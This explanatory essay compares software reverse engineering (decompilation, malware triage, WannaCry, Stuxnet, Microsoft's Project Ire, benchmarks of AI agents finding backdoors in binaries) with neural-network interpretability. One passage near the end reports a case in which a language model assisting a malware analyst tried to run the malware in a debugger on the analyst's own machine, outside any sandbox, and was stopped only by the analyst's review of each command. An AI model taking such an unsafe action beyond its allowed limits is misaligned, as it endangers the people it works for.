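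Many decompilers also give each assignment its own name, a method called static single assignment. This lets them separate the two uses of `%eax` in `sum_array`. The final value of `%eax` does not come from the counter, so the decompiler can treat the two as separate variables.

Type recovery infers each value's type from how the program handles it. The example uses `%rsi` and `%rdi` as addresses, moves one byte at a time and advances by one, so both are probably pointers to lists of one-byte values. This doesn't prove that the bytes are letters. Some systems also watch the actual values as the program runs, which has the usual limits of dynamic analysis. Other ambiguities can't be resolved from the code. Shypula and colleagues mention that a structure of two whole numbers and a list of two whole numbers can compile to identical instructions.

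### Recognising a string copy

Programs contain a lot of standard library code, and analysts don't want to work out what it does each time. Hex-Rays uses FLIRT to recognise library functions by their signatures. Exact signatures can fail when another compiler produces different bytes for the same function. For example, it might advance the first address with `48 ff c6` instead of `48 83 c6 01`, which has the same effect here. Matching also fails if the compiler has copied the library function into a larger one, because there is no separate function to match.

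The decompiler has a better chance after structuring, the stage that turns the control-flow graph into loops and conditions. A block that ends with a test and jumps back to its own beginning is a `do … while` loop. The output might now look like this:

```
void FUN_00401150(char *param_1, char *param_2) {
  char c;
  do {
    c = *param_2;
    *param_1 = c;
    param_2 = param_2 + 1;
    param_1 = param_1 + 1;
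  } while (c != 0);
}
```

At this level, the reader no longer needs to know which instruction advanced the address. Abusabha and Hwang describe two decompilers, DREAM and DREAM++, whose rules find the bodies of known library functions inside larger pieces of code and replace them with calls to those functions. Such a rule could reduce the whole loop to `strcpy(param_1, param_2)`, a call to C's standard function for copying strings. The decompilers can also name the variables passed to `strcpy` after their roles as source and destination, which makes the surrounding code easier to read.

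Before replacing the loop with a call to `strcpy`, the decompiler must check that the surrounding code doesn't rely on whatever the loop left in the registers, because the real `strcpy` also returns the address of the copy. Even then, the call only describes what the code does, and the programmer may have written the loop by hand.

### When the structure doesn't fit

Structuring is harder in larger functions. Most decompilers compare parts of the graph with a set of known shapes, and where nothing fits they insert a `goto`, an instruction to jump to another line. Yakdan, Eschweiler and colleagues (2015), in *No More Gotos*, counted 1,571 gotos in Hex-Rays output for a sample of the Zeus malware, or about one every 32 lines. Their decompiler, DREAM, produces none. It works out the condition under which each block runs, then builds the loops and conditionals from those conditions.

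Basque, Bajaj and colleagues (2024), in *Ahoy SAILR! There is No Need to DREAM of C*, argue that a decompiler should remove only the `goto` statements that were not in the original source code. Programmers do write some themselves, and version 6.1 of the Linux kernel contains 3,754. Most of the gotos that decompilers add result from compiler optimisations. For example, a compiler may duplicate a few lines so that the program can skip a test whose result is already certain. When Basque and colleagues switched off the responsible optimisations one after another and recompiled a set of standard utilities, the number of gotos in the Hex-Rays output fell from 3,002 to 602.

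Their algorithm, SAILR, tries to undo these optimisations. They tested it on 7,355 functions whose source code contained 1,367 gotos. Hex-Rays produced 6,115 gotos and SAILR 2,673, while DREAM again produced none. They also measured how many changes it would take to turn the control-flow graph of the decompiled code into that of the source. DREAM's output was the furthest from the source, with an average of 45.99 changes, compared with 22.52 for Hex-Rays and 22.64 for SAILR. SAILR was therefore no closer to the source than Hex-Rays, despite producing fewer than half as many gotos. *SoK: No Goto, No Cry?* (Behner, Enders and Padilla, 2025) reports that matching known shapes is still the prevalent method in both commercial and open-source decompilers.

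### Decompilers built on language models

Researchers have also trained neural networks to decompile, starting in 2018 with a system that translated short snippets. Many recent systems rewrite a conventional decompiler's output. Their code is easier to read but often wrong. For example, LLM4Decompile left out a check from the function `createDimensions`. Shypula and colleagues built Decaf to catch such mistakes after observing that a model's first output is not always its best.

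Decaf passes Ghidra's output to a language model with 22 billion parameters, which writes 32 versions of the source code. Decaf compiles them and discards those that fail. If one compiles to the same bytes as the original function, Decaf chooses it. Otherwise a second model, with 32 billion parameters, compares the machine code of each version with the original and estimates which is most likely to behave the same way.

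The table gives results for functions from open-source projects, compiled with optimisation and stripped of their names. The last column measures how much of the text would have to change to match the original source, so lower is better.

| Method | Passes the tests | Same bytes after recompiling | Distance from source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | 34.2% | 17.9% | 70.7% |
| Ghidra with added declarations | 80.3% | 40.8% | 70.7% |
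| LLM4Decompile | 24.0% | 14.1% | 61.2% |
| Idioms | 26.0% | 19.1% | 62.2% |
| Decaf, one attempt | 59.1% | 38.0% | 59.2% |
| Decaf, best of 32 | 83.9% | 70.9% | 55.5% |

Ghidra's unmodified output scored far below Decaf's on the tests and usually failed to compile because it referred to functions and types without declaring them. When Shypula and colleagues added the declarations automatically, Ghidra came within four percentage points of Decaf. The language model's clearer advantages are that its output is closer to the source and compiles to identical bytes much more often.

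The selection step also seems to matter more than the model. When Shypula and colleagues used the step to choose among 32 attempts by the older LLM4Decompile, that model's score rose from 24.0 to 73.5 percent.

Readable names can still mislead. Decaf's version of `createDimensions` behaves correctly, but it is called `get_shape` and stores the two factors as the columns and rows of an image, although the original has nothing to do with images. An analyst who trusted these names would misunderstand the program's purpose.

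The test functions also came from ordinary, unobfuscated software, and Shypula and colleagues do not claim that Decaf will work on malware. They assumed they knew which compiler had produced the binary. When they used a different compiler to check the candidates, the score fell from 83.9 to about 70 percent and no function matched byte for byte.

### Checking the result

The most direct check is to compile the decompiled code, run it on the same inputs as the original and compare the results. Shypula and colleagues obtained the first column of the table this way, and they warn that the tests may not be thorough enough. Suppose a decompiled version of the string copy stopped just before it copied the final zero. If the destination was already full of zeros, the result would look correct.

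Passing tests also doesn't make decompiled code suitable for every purpose. Shypula and colleagues took small programs with known security flaws, all of which an automatic scanner had found in the source code. They compiled the programs, decompiled them with Decaf and ran the scanner again. It found only 17.6 percent of the flaws, and less than 1 percent when they used Ghidra instead.

Mathematical proof can replace some of the testing. *CF-GKAT* (2024) presents a method for checking whether two pieces of code carry out the same actions in the same order under the same circumstances. The method can compare a control-flow graph with the loops and conditions a decompiler has made from it. This would catch a mistake in structuring, but not an instruction the disassembler had already misread.

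A stricter check is to recompile the code and compare the bytes. If the whole file is identical, the new source, compiled in the same way, must behave exactly like the original on every input, so no tests are needed. Abusabha and Hwang describe Decompetition, which gives people immediate feedback as they revise their code towards this goal. The feedback shows them when to stop, which a judgement about readability can't do. The check is slightly weaker for single functions. Shypula and colleagues ignore bytes that hold addresses still to be filled in, so a match doesn't confirm which other functions the code calls.

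Producing an identical file still doesn't recover the original names and comments. The check can also reject correct code, since about 13 percent of Decaf's functions passed the tests without matching. It can even reject the most readable code. The version of the example that calls `strcpy` is the easiest to understand, but a compiler might turn it into a function call, which wouldn't match the original loop.

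Video-game enthusiasts have long pursued byte-identical decompilation to reconstruct the lost source code of classic games. This is about as close as reverse engineers come to full reconstruction, and it takes much more work than answering a question about one part of a program. Even someone who understands a function still has to write source code that the right compiler, with the right settings, turns into exactly the same bytes, and they have to do this for every function, including the uninteresting ones. Schulte and colleagues tried to automate the search by evolving candidate programs from a collection of human-written code, but Abusabha and Hwang note that this method depends on what the collection contains and is difficult to scale.

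### Which stages might help with neural networks?

Neel Nanda's notes on his conversation with Itay Yona describe expert reverse engineers who make educated guesses and look closely only at the details that matter. In a reply, Florian Magin argued that the notes had left out the tools, and that experts can work this way because decades of engineering have automated so much of the rest. Magin had spent three years working on automated reverse engineering and admitted to a bias in its favour. Tools like IDA and Ghidra may analyse a large binary for hours before anyone begins to read it.

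Magin accepted one reader's objection that computer scientists have drawn machines as graphs since the field began, but replied that good tools make the work enormously faster, even for experts. The history of decompilers supports him. Maurice Halstead worked on one in the 1960s, and Crussell counts more than 13,000 recorded changes to Ghidra between its public release in 2019 and October 2024. Even Decaf starts from Ghidra's output.

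Magin thought the later stages of a decompiler might carry over to neural networks, but that the earlier ones would be much less useful. Researchers can already write a network down as a graph of calculations, which he thought was at roughly the same level as the graphs in the middle of a decompiler, and nobody has to guess which of a network's numbers are weights. The later stages look for patterns in the graph and replace each with a single, larger concept, as when a decompiler replaces a complicated group of instructions with `strcpy`. He suggested that induction heads, which are parts of a language model that help it continue a repeated sequence, might be a first step towards this, but said he hadn't studied them enough to be confident.

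He expected the search to be harder in networks. Compilers often save space by keeping a single copy of a function, which the program calls from many places, and he doubted that networks would be organised this way. As with the adders in the games-console chip, researchers would also have to know what a network's common routines are before they could write rules for recognising them.

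## How do malware analysts reach a verdict without reading the whole program?

Even with good tools, an analyst has far more code than anyone could read. Itay Yona, a reverse engineer Neel Nanda interviewed for *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, works on files ranging from a few to hundreds of megabytes. A ten-megabyte file is about 360,000 times as large as the function `sum_array`. Yona therefore tries to understand as much as he can while translating as few instructions as possible. He starts with strong guesses about how the program works, then looks in the file for the few facts he needs to determine which guess is right.

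### Yona's shortcuts

The analyst's main technique is to run the program on many inputs to get a sense of what it does and form hypotheses about how it works. He then looks for inputs that would produce different results under different hypotheses. For example, a calendar program might store a date as text or as a number of days. To find out which, the analyst could enter 31 February. If the program accepts the date unchanged, it probably stores text, and if the date turns into 3 March, it probably counts days.

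Yona also tries to think like the programmer. Compilers and operating systems add a lot of code unrelated to a program's purpose, so he thinks in terms of C code where he can, and seldom about individual registers. He told Nanda that beginners follow every value from place to place. He compared them to new chess players, who worry about whether the opponent can capture each piece. Expert players see these threats automatically and have attention left for strategy.

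One of his examples is the image editor Photoshop, which at one time required a serial number and showed a pop-up window if the number was wrong. To open the pop-up, the program has to call a standard Windows function, `MessageBoxA`, and a disassembler can list every place that does so. An analyst who wants to find the code that checks the serial number opens Photoshop in a debugger, a tool that can pause a running program, and sets a breakpoint (a place to pause) at each of these calls. Then the analyst types a wrong number. The program pauses at one of the breakpoints, which must be the call that produces the message.

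The debugger also displays the call stack, a list of the functions that are waiting for another function to finish. If function A called function B, and B called `MessageBoxA`, all three are on the list. The function that rejected the number is probably there too, or else one of the listed functions called it a moment earlier. The analyst now has a handful of functions to examine instead of thousands, without having to learn how Photoshop edits images.

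In Yona's other example, an analyst has no pop-up to help find the part of a program that decompresses images. The analyst expects that part to multiply many floating-point numbers, which are numbers with a fractional part, such as 0.7071. Processors have separate instructions for floating-point arithmetic, so these instructions are easy to spot in disassembled code, and Yona says they are unusual in other contexts. Suppose that 200 of the program's 5,000 functions get data from the code that opens image files, but most of those only copy it or check its size. Suppose also that 40 functions do a lot of floating-point multiplication, some for unrelated reasons. If only three functions are in both groups, the analyst can read those three first.

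Neither clue would be convincing without the other, and even together they can fail. PNG, for example, compresses images without floating-point arithmetic, so this search would miss code that opens PNG files.

### Watching reverse engineers at work

Yona was describing his own habits, whereas *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers’ Processes* (Votipka, Rabin and colleagues, 2019) reports observations of 16 practitioners, five of whom analyse malware. Each chose a program they had recently taken apart and repeated the work on a shared screen while an interviewer asked about their decisions. The original analyses had taken several hours to weeks, while the interviews averaged 70 minutes.

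Votipka and colleagues divide the process they observed into three phases, starting with an overview. Fifteen of the 16 reverse engineers listed the text in the program and the outside functions it calls, and seven ran it to see how it behaves. One of the seven saw a pop-up about the limited features of a free version, then searched the disassembled code for the words of the message because he expected to find the licence check nearby. This is similar to Yona's Photoshop example, except that this engineer searched for text instead of setting breakpoints.

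Next, they scanned the most promising functions for "beacons", patterns that suggest what a piece of code does. One participant was studying software from a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He noticed the addresses of several well-known websites, calls that open connections, and a check on whether the result was zero. He concluded that the program was testing for internet access, because he had often seen malware do this. Another participant saw an unfamiliar function in a card game count from 0 to 51, decided it was setting up a deck of cards, and stopped reading.

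Thirteen participants tried to answer specific questions by running the program under chosen conditions to see whether it did what they expected. One malware analyst thought he recognised the Blowfish encryption method, so he ran the malware and a public version of Blowfish on a file of zeros to check whether the malware used a modified version. Some participants also read code line by line, but Votipka and colleagues never saw anyone read more than 50 lines this way.

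These observations match most of Yona's account, except that he runs the program first, while most of these participants began with the code and ran the program later to test an idea. The participants also already knew how their analyses had ended, which may have made their work seem more direct than it was, even though the interviewer encouraged them to include dead ends. Votipka and colleagues caution that a study of this kind can't show how common or effective a method is.

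*RE-Mind* (Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues, 2022) measured effectiveness more directly by giving 72 people the same two unfamiliar programs. Participants had to work out which input would make each program print "Success!!". One program required three connections, and the other required a sorted list of at least four numbers. A website displayed the disassembled code in blocks and blurred every block except the one under the mouse pointer, so the researchers could record what each person read and for how long.

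Experts took 92 minutes on average and novices 340. Part of this gap arises because Mantovani and colleagues counted everyone who took longer than 172 minutes as a novice. The reading records are more informative. The programs had 155 blocks in total, and 94 of them mattered for the solution. The median expert never looked at 24 of the blocks, while the median novice skipped only 6. Experts also dismissed about 22 percent of the blocks after a single look of less than two seconds, compared with 7 percent for novices.

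Experts save time by reading less, as Yona said, but the median expert still looked at 131 of the 155 blocks. Both groups spent between 8 and 9 percent of their time on irrelevant functions in the second program. The experts usually didn't start with an overview. Only 36 percent of them had seen 70 percent of the blocks after 30 percent of their time, compared with 69 percent of the novices. The five fastest experts worked through the code steadily, with no initial survey.

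But the two programs had only 146 and 207 lines of source code, and Mantovani and colleagues suspect that an overview is more useful in larger ones. Their participants also had no debugger or decompiler and could not run the programs, so they could not use Yona's main technique. The study is good evidence about how experts read code, but it provides little evidence about how they reach a verdict without reading most of it.

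### From known files to disassembly

Malware analysts also save time by not analysing most files. Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues (2021), in *An Inside Look into the Practice of Malware Analysis*, interviewed 21 professionals at 18 companies. Most of those who gave a figure studied between 5 and 20 samples a week, far fewer than arrive, so they needed a way to choose. One participant described "the tiered approach" of running a sample, running it again on different equipment if nothing happened, and taking the code apart only if that failed too.

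An email attachment that claims to be an invoice could go through four steps, each more expensive than the last.

1. **Lookup.** A computer calculates the file's hash, a short value derived from all its bytes, and compares it with the hashes of known files. This takes a fraction of a second. If the invoice is an exact copy of known malware, the analysts already have their verdict, but changing a single byte would give it a different hash.
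2. **Signatures.** A scanner looks for patterns that other members of a malware family share, such as an internet address or a sequence of instructions. Many analysts write these patterns in a format called YARA. A match suggests that the invoice is a variant of something familiar, and analysts usually give variants a lower priority.
3. **Sandbox run.** The analyst runs the invoice in a sandbox, usually for some minutes, and looks for harmful behaviour.
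4. **Targeted disassembly.** If the run leaves an important question open, the analyst reads the part of the code that might answer it. Perhaps the invoice downloads a second program only under certain conditions, and the analyst needs to know what they are.

The sandbox often helps with the later reading as well. Many malware authors pack their programs by compressing or encrypting the code, which the program restores only when it runs. A scanner that searches the packed file will find few recognisable strings. Seven of the participants therefore ran the sample, and one explained, "It’s much easier to run it and let it decrypt itself." Some malware does nothing malicious if it detects a virtual machine, so four participants said they would then try a physical computer.

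The effort required rises steeply towards the end of an analysis. Apvrille and Nakov (2025), in *Malware analysis assisted by AI with R2AI*, estimate that fully understanding a sample takes between one and ten days. Yong Wong and colleagues found that the purpose of the work largely determined how thoroughly people analysed a sample and the order of their steps. Three participants who wrote reports on a sample's capabilities or assigned it to a family preferred to read the code first and used the sandbox only occasionally. Most of the others ran the sample early, which again differs from the order Votipka and colleagues observed.

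### Three questions about one file

Companies may want different things from the same analysis. In McKenzie's *Machine learning meets malware, with Caleb Fenton*, Fenton, a co-founder of the security firm Delphos Labs, points out that antivirus software determines only whether a file is bad. A small company can then wipe the infected computer and carry on, but a company that a foreign government might target also wants to know what the attackers took and whether they are still inside its network.

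For the invoice, three questions might look like this:

| Question | Evidence that could be enough | What can remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Is it harmful? | in the sandbox, it encrypts the user's documents and demands money | everything else it can do |
| What does it do? | a list of its capabilities, with the code responsible for each | who wrote it, and why |
| How can others detect and remove it? | bytes that every copy contains, and a list of the changes it makes to a computer | how most of its code works |

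An analyst can establish that a file is harmful from one clear observation, but finding everything the file does has no natural stopping point, because there may always be another capability the analyst hasn't noticed. A signature used to detect malware should be distinctive and hard for the malware's developers to change, but it doesn't have to come from the harmful part of the program. For example, a misspelled error message could identify a whole family of ransomware without showing how the encryption works.

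The analysts Yong Wong and colleagues interviewed had specialised in much the same way. One collected hashes, addresses and domain names to block them, twelve looked for harmful behaviour, and seven studied attackers' techniques across many samples (one interview lacked the detail to classify). Those seven have to understand the most, but they too had particular questions in mind. One, for instance, concentrated on the messages that malware exchanges with the servers that control it, which helped him group samples into families and track how those families changed.

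### WannaCry and Stuxnet

Analysts sometimes stop malware before they understand it, as Marcus Hutchins did when he registered WannaCry's domain on 12 May 2017. Registering it was sensible because malware often contacts a domain to receive instructions, so whoever owns the domain may be able to interfere. WannaCry's domain instead worked as an off switch.

Hutchins later guessed that the malware's authors had meant the domain check to detect sandboxes. Some sandboxes answer requests for any domain, even an unregistered one, so a reply would suggest that the malware was being analyzed. After Hutchins registered the domain, every infected computer that could reach it got a reply, and the malware shut down as if it were in a sandbox. He couldn't confirm what the authors intended, but he didn't need to, because his test runs had already established what the check did.

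Registering the domain didn't recover files that WannaCry had already encrypted, and the malware could still run on computers that couldn't reach the domain because they had no direct internet connection. Within days, researchers found versions that checked a different domain, and others with no working check. More than a year later, in August 2018, a variant of WannaCry interrupted production at the chip manufacturer TSMC. The registration had given people time to install the Windows update that fixed the vulnerability, but their computers still needed the update.

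The analysts who worked on Stuxnet had the opposite experience. They learned to detect and block it long before they knew what it was for. VirusBlokAda, an antivirus company in Belarus, found the worm in June 2010 while helping a customer in Iran. It spread on USB sticks through a previously unknown flaw in how Windows displayed shortcut icons. Antivirus companies were detecting it by July, and Microsoft fixed the flaw in early August.

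By then, analysts also knew that Stuxnet searched for Siemens software used to program industrial controllers, the small computers that operate pumps, motors and valves. Many people assumed it was stealing industrial secrets. In August, researchers at the security company Symantec reported that it could secretly change the code on the controllers themselves. They could read this code, but it mostly wrote numbers to unnamed equipment, so they still did not know what the equipment was.

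The answer came partly from outside the file. Symantec publicly asked for help, and a Dutch specialist in Profibus, a type of network that connects controllers to machinery, sent information that let its researchers identify the devices. In November, Symantec reported that Stuxnet searched for frequency converters, which control the speed of motors, from two manufacturers, one Finnish and one Iranian. If the converters were running at between 807 and 1,210 hertz, the worm would raise the frequency to 1,410 hertz, drop it to 2, and later return it to 1,064. Centrifuges that enrich uranium are among the few machines that run that fast.

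Stuxnet also contained a second attack, on a different model of controller, which Symantec's researchers could describe only in part. In 2013, Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, published a detailed account of it. According to him, the attack closes valves to raise the pressure inside the centrifuges. To interpret numbers such as 1,410 and 1,064, the analysts needed knowledge of the machines as well as skill in disassembly.

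### Project Ire

Such investigations take too much work for ordinary files, so companies have begun to automate some of the reading. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Microsoft announced a system called Project Ire in August 2025. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes a language model that can use decompilers, sandboxes and other tools. The system receives a file with no information about its origin. Automated tools first identify the file's type and the areas that seem worth examining, and other tools reconstruct the control-flow graph. The model then examines functions one at a time and records the evidence for each claim, so a person can check how it reached its verdict.

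No automatic test can show whether that verdict is right, whereas a decompiled function can be checked by recompiling it and comparing the bytes. Project Ire instead uses a validator, which compares the claims in the report with the recorded evidence and with statements from human experts. In one case, the model found code that shut down antivirus programs, but it also mistook another function for a defence against debuggers. The validator flagged the second claim as unsupported. The verdict of "malicious" was still correct, because it rested on the code that shut down antivirus programs.

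Microsoft published the results of two tests. The first used publicly available Windows drivers, which are programs that let Windows communicate with hardware. The second used nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's other automated systems could not classify and that were waiting for human experts.

| | Drivers | Hard files |
|---|---|---|
| Share of malicious files that Ire detected (recall) | 83% | 26% |
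| Share of harmless files that it wrongly flagged (false positives) | 2% | 4% |
| Share of flagged files that were malicious (precision) | 98% | 89% |

The second test is closer to the work Microsoft intends Project Ire to do. The system missed about three quarters of the malware in that test, so an expert still needs to check any file it clears. Its positive verdicts were much more useful, and one was strong enough for Microsoft to automatically block a sample from a sophisticated attack group. Microsoft announced in a later description, *Project Ire*, that the system will become part of its Defender security software under the name Binary Analyzer.

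### Why most alarms can be false

A precision of 89 percent seems to mean that people can usually trust an alarm. But precision depends on how common malware is among the files, as well as on the detector. Suppose that 1 file in 1,000 is malicious, and that a detector catches 90 percent of malicious files and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. In a batch of 100,000 files, the results would be:

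| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged files are malicious, or about 8 percent. The detector makes few mistakes on any one harmless file, but there are so many harmless files that its mistakes outnumber its successes by eleven to one. In general, if *b* is the share of files that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, then

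precision = *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The false-positive rate in this example would have to fall from 1 percent to about 0.09 percent for even half of the alarms to be correct.

By the same formula, Microsoft's figures imply that about 55 percent of the files in each test were malicious. If Project Ire had the same detection and false-positive rates in a collection with 1 malicious file in 1,000, its precision would fall from 98 to 4 percent at the rates for drivers, and from 89 to less than 1 percent at the rates for hard files. A scan of every file on a computer therefore shouldn't be expected to match the precision in Microsoft's tests. Microsoft's results aren't misleading, though, because the files that reach human experts are much more suspicious than average.

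This is another reason to work in steps. If a second detector with the same error rates examined the 1,089 flagged files, it would flag 81 of the malicious ones and about 10 of the harmless ones, raising the precision to 89 percent. But the two detectors together would miss 19 malicious files, while the first alone would miss 10.

That calculation assumes that the detectors make their mistakes independently, which is often false. McKenzie's guest Fenton gives the example of VMProtect, a code-disguising tool that he says almost no commercial software uses. If someone uses it to disguise a program that only displays "hello world", VirusTotal, a website that runs many antivirus products, will probably report the program as malware. A second scanner that flags the same disguise would repeat the first one's mistake. Running the program in a sandbox would be a better second step, because it would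 show that the program only displays its greeting.

### Language-model agents and hidden backdoors

Backdoors in otherwise normal programs are harder to find than ordinary malware because almost all of the code is legitimate. For *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) added backdoors to open-source network software, removed the names that normally help a reader, and gave the binaries to language-model agents. In most tasks, an agent had to say whether a binary had a backdoor and, if so, give the address of the function containing it. The backdoors were fairly simple, and the researchers thought a skilled person could find them without much trouble.

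Claude Opus 4.5 found a backdoor in a web server within five minutes. It searched the text in the files for suspicious words and found nothing, so it listed the outside functions that each part of the server calls. One part used `popen`, which runs commands on the computer. The model traced this to a function whose name had not been removed, `li_check_debug_header`, and decompiled it. The function took a command from an undocumented field in a web request and ran it, so anyone who knew about the field could control the server. Finally, the model checked that the server used the function. This process resembles the sequence of overview, scanning and testing that human experts follow, although the function's name was a strong clue.

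A newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, failed on dnsmasq, a program that assigns addresses to computers on a network. It found the right function and saw that the function ran a command, but concluded that this was dnsmasq's legitimate feature for running scripts. It never checked where the command came from, which was a message that any computer on the network could send. The model made a reasonable guess from a familiar pattern, as Yona recommends, but skipped the experiment that would have refuted it.

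Opus 4.6 had the best score in the original results, finding 49 percent of the backdoors. On clean binaries, the models reported nonexistent problems 28 percent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, described a backdoor in the code that reads a server's settings, although the source code contained none. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, an updated table from the same project, lists two better combinations of detection rate and false-positive rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49 percent of the backdoors with a false-positive rate of 17 percent, and GPT-5.2-Codex, at its highest reasoning setting, found 46 percent with no false positives.

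If 1 program in 1,000 had a backdoor, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rates would produce almost 350 false alarms for each backdoor it found. The score of zero is much more promising, but the benchmark has only 33 tasks, and not all of them test for false positives. Grabowski and colleagues think a practical detector should wrongly flag fewer than 0.001 percent of clean programs. To show this with reasonable confidence, a model would have to examine about 300,000 clean programs without a false alarm.

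More recent models have also struggled with more realistic programs. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) introduces SRE-Bench, a set of reverse engineering tasks using programs that the models can't have seen in training. The programs are realistic in size and include protections against analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 31.5 percent of the tasks, and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 26.9 percent. Compiler optimisation made relatively little difference to their results. These figures count only complete solutions, so they probably understate how often a model could learn enough about a program to answer a narrower question.

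For now, there is better evidence for models as assistants. Apvrille and Nakov used several, mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, to analyse recent malware for Linux and for internet-connected devices, then compared the results with reports by independent researchers. Using the models was clearly faster, even counting the time spent finding what they had made up or missed, and the quality of the analysis was equal or better overall. But the results were good only when an experienced analyst guided the model throughout. In one session, the model tried to start the malware in a debugger on the analyst's own computer, outside any sandbox. The malware might have infected that computer if the analyst hadn't been reviewing each command before it ran.

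## How do learned weights differ from compiled programs?

Reverse engineers can skip most of a program because they have learned to use the regularities of compiled code. It usually keeps each value in its own place, it runs only some of its instructions at a time, and much of it follows programmers' habits or comes from familiar libraries. Trained networks are less regular, but they give researchers some kinds of access that malware analysts never get.

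### Several features in the same numbers

A decompiler can separate the two uses of `%eax` in `sum_array` because the register never holds the counter and the total at the same time. Superposition is harder to undo because a network holds several features in the same numbers at once.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this in networks small enough to analyse completely. Each network receives a list of feature values, squeezes it into a shorter list, and tries to restore the original:

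h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the list of features, h is the shorter list, and x′ is the reconstruction. Each column of the weight matrix W is the direction that represents one feature. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and it reads the features back out. b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero.

Suppose there are three equally important features, but h has only two numbers. The network can represent the features as three arrows of length 1 on a flat page, 120 degrees apart:

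- feature 1: (1, 0)
- feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

To store the features, the network multiplies each arrow by the value of its feature and adds up the results. If only feature 1 is present, with a value of 1, then h is (1, 0). To read a feature, the network multiplies h by that feature's arrow, number by number, and adds the products. Reading feature 1 gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, which is correct. Reading feature 2 gives 1 × −0.5 + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, although feature 2 is absent. Every reading picks up minus half of each other feature, because the cosine of 120 degrees is −½. In this case ReLU removes the error (with b set to zero), but it can't always do so:

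| True values of the three features | Readings | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The arrangement works only if the features rarely occur together. If each is present 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, two or more coincide on about 0.7 percent of inputs. If each is present half the time, they coincide on half of all inputs. Elhage and colleagues saw the effect of this in networks they trained to represent five features in two dimensions. The networks stored only the two most important features when the features were common, but stored more than two, with some errors, when they were rare.

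Neither number in h is a variable in the programmer's sense. A researcher who watched only the first would see 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for both feature 2 and feature 3, so couldn't tell those two apart. The numbers also depend on an arbitrary choice. Rotating all three arrows by 30 degrees, along with the weights that read the features, changes every value in h but not the network's output. Elhage and colleagues make the same point about the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model.

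Superposition also affects the connections between features. Multiplying Wᵀ by W in the example gives nine connections, from each original feature to each reconstructed one. Three have strength 1 and copy the features. The other six have strength −0.5 and exist only because the features share space. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such connections "interference weights". A researcher who found the right features could still mistake interference weights for part of the algorithm. The two kinds are easy to separate here, but in a more complicated toy model their sizes overlapped. Testing each connection is impractical, since a model with ten million features would have 10¹⁴ of them. The note, which is informal and tentative, suggests that interference weights may be the main obstacle to understanding a whole model at once.

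Elhage and colleagues suspected that the neat shapes in their results were partly a quirk of the toy networks. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) examined four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token (a word or piece of a word) as a feature and looked at the final layer, which has to represent more than 50,000 tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions. They found strong superposition in all four families, with much smaller overlaps than in the triangle, typically about 1/√m for m dimensions. For 4,096 dimensions this is about 0.016, compared with 0.5 in the triangle. But if a hundred features were present at once and their effects were independent, the combined error would still be about 0.16. This is good evidence for superposition in the output layer, but it doesn't show how the layers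 in between arrange more abstract features.

Real features also tend to occur together. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks on lists of the words that appear in internet texts. They found that the networks arranged features that often appear together to reinforce one another. For instance, "beach" and "sand" might point in similar directions, so that each makes the other easier to read. An analyst who filtered out every overlap as noise would remove something the network uses.

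*Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda, notes that software usually stores its inputs in standard formats, which give a reverse engineer a place to start. In every PNG image, for example, the 17th to 20th bytes hold the width, so an analyst can trace how the program uses those four bytes. A language model's input is often documented too, in a published table that matches numbers to tokens, but there is no such table for the values computed after the first layer. Sharkey and colleagues add that a representation may be spread over several components or even several layers, in which case it has no single location.

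### Code that doesn't run

Because programs branch, an analyst studying one run can ignore the code it skips. WannaCry, for example, skipped its encryption code if the domain it checked responded. With tools that record which instructions a program executes, an analyst can enter a valid serial number, then an invalid one, and see where the two runs diverge. An analyst who suspects a backdoor can start by reading the instructions that never ran.

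An ordinary, or "dense", network uses nearly all its weights on every input, so a record of which weights it used to name the capital of Peru would look the same as a record for translating a poem. Researchers have to compare how much each part contributed, and they cannot narrow the search for a backdoor to unused weights. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes the neurons of dense models as firing on almost all tokens, so that the output of any group of them mixes many concepts.

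Networks do contain something like branches. A neuron with the ReLU rule either passes its value on or blocks it, which gives it two states. `sum_array` has one conditional jump, and a person can consider both outcomes. A thousand such neurons could have up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of states, and nobody can work through them case by case. (Many recent language models use smoother rules, which don't even have a clear point at which the neuron switches off.)

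Mixture-of-experts models are a partial exception. They replace some large dense layers with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. If the router picks 8 of a layer's 64 experts, only an eighth of that layer's expert weights process the token. *The Expert Strikes Back* reports that neurons in the experts respond to fewer unrelated concepts than neurons in dense models, and argues that researchers can treat each expert as an interpretable module. This would give researchers back some of what a debugger offers, since they could list the experts that handled a token and study those first.

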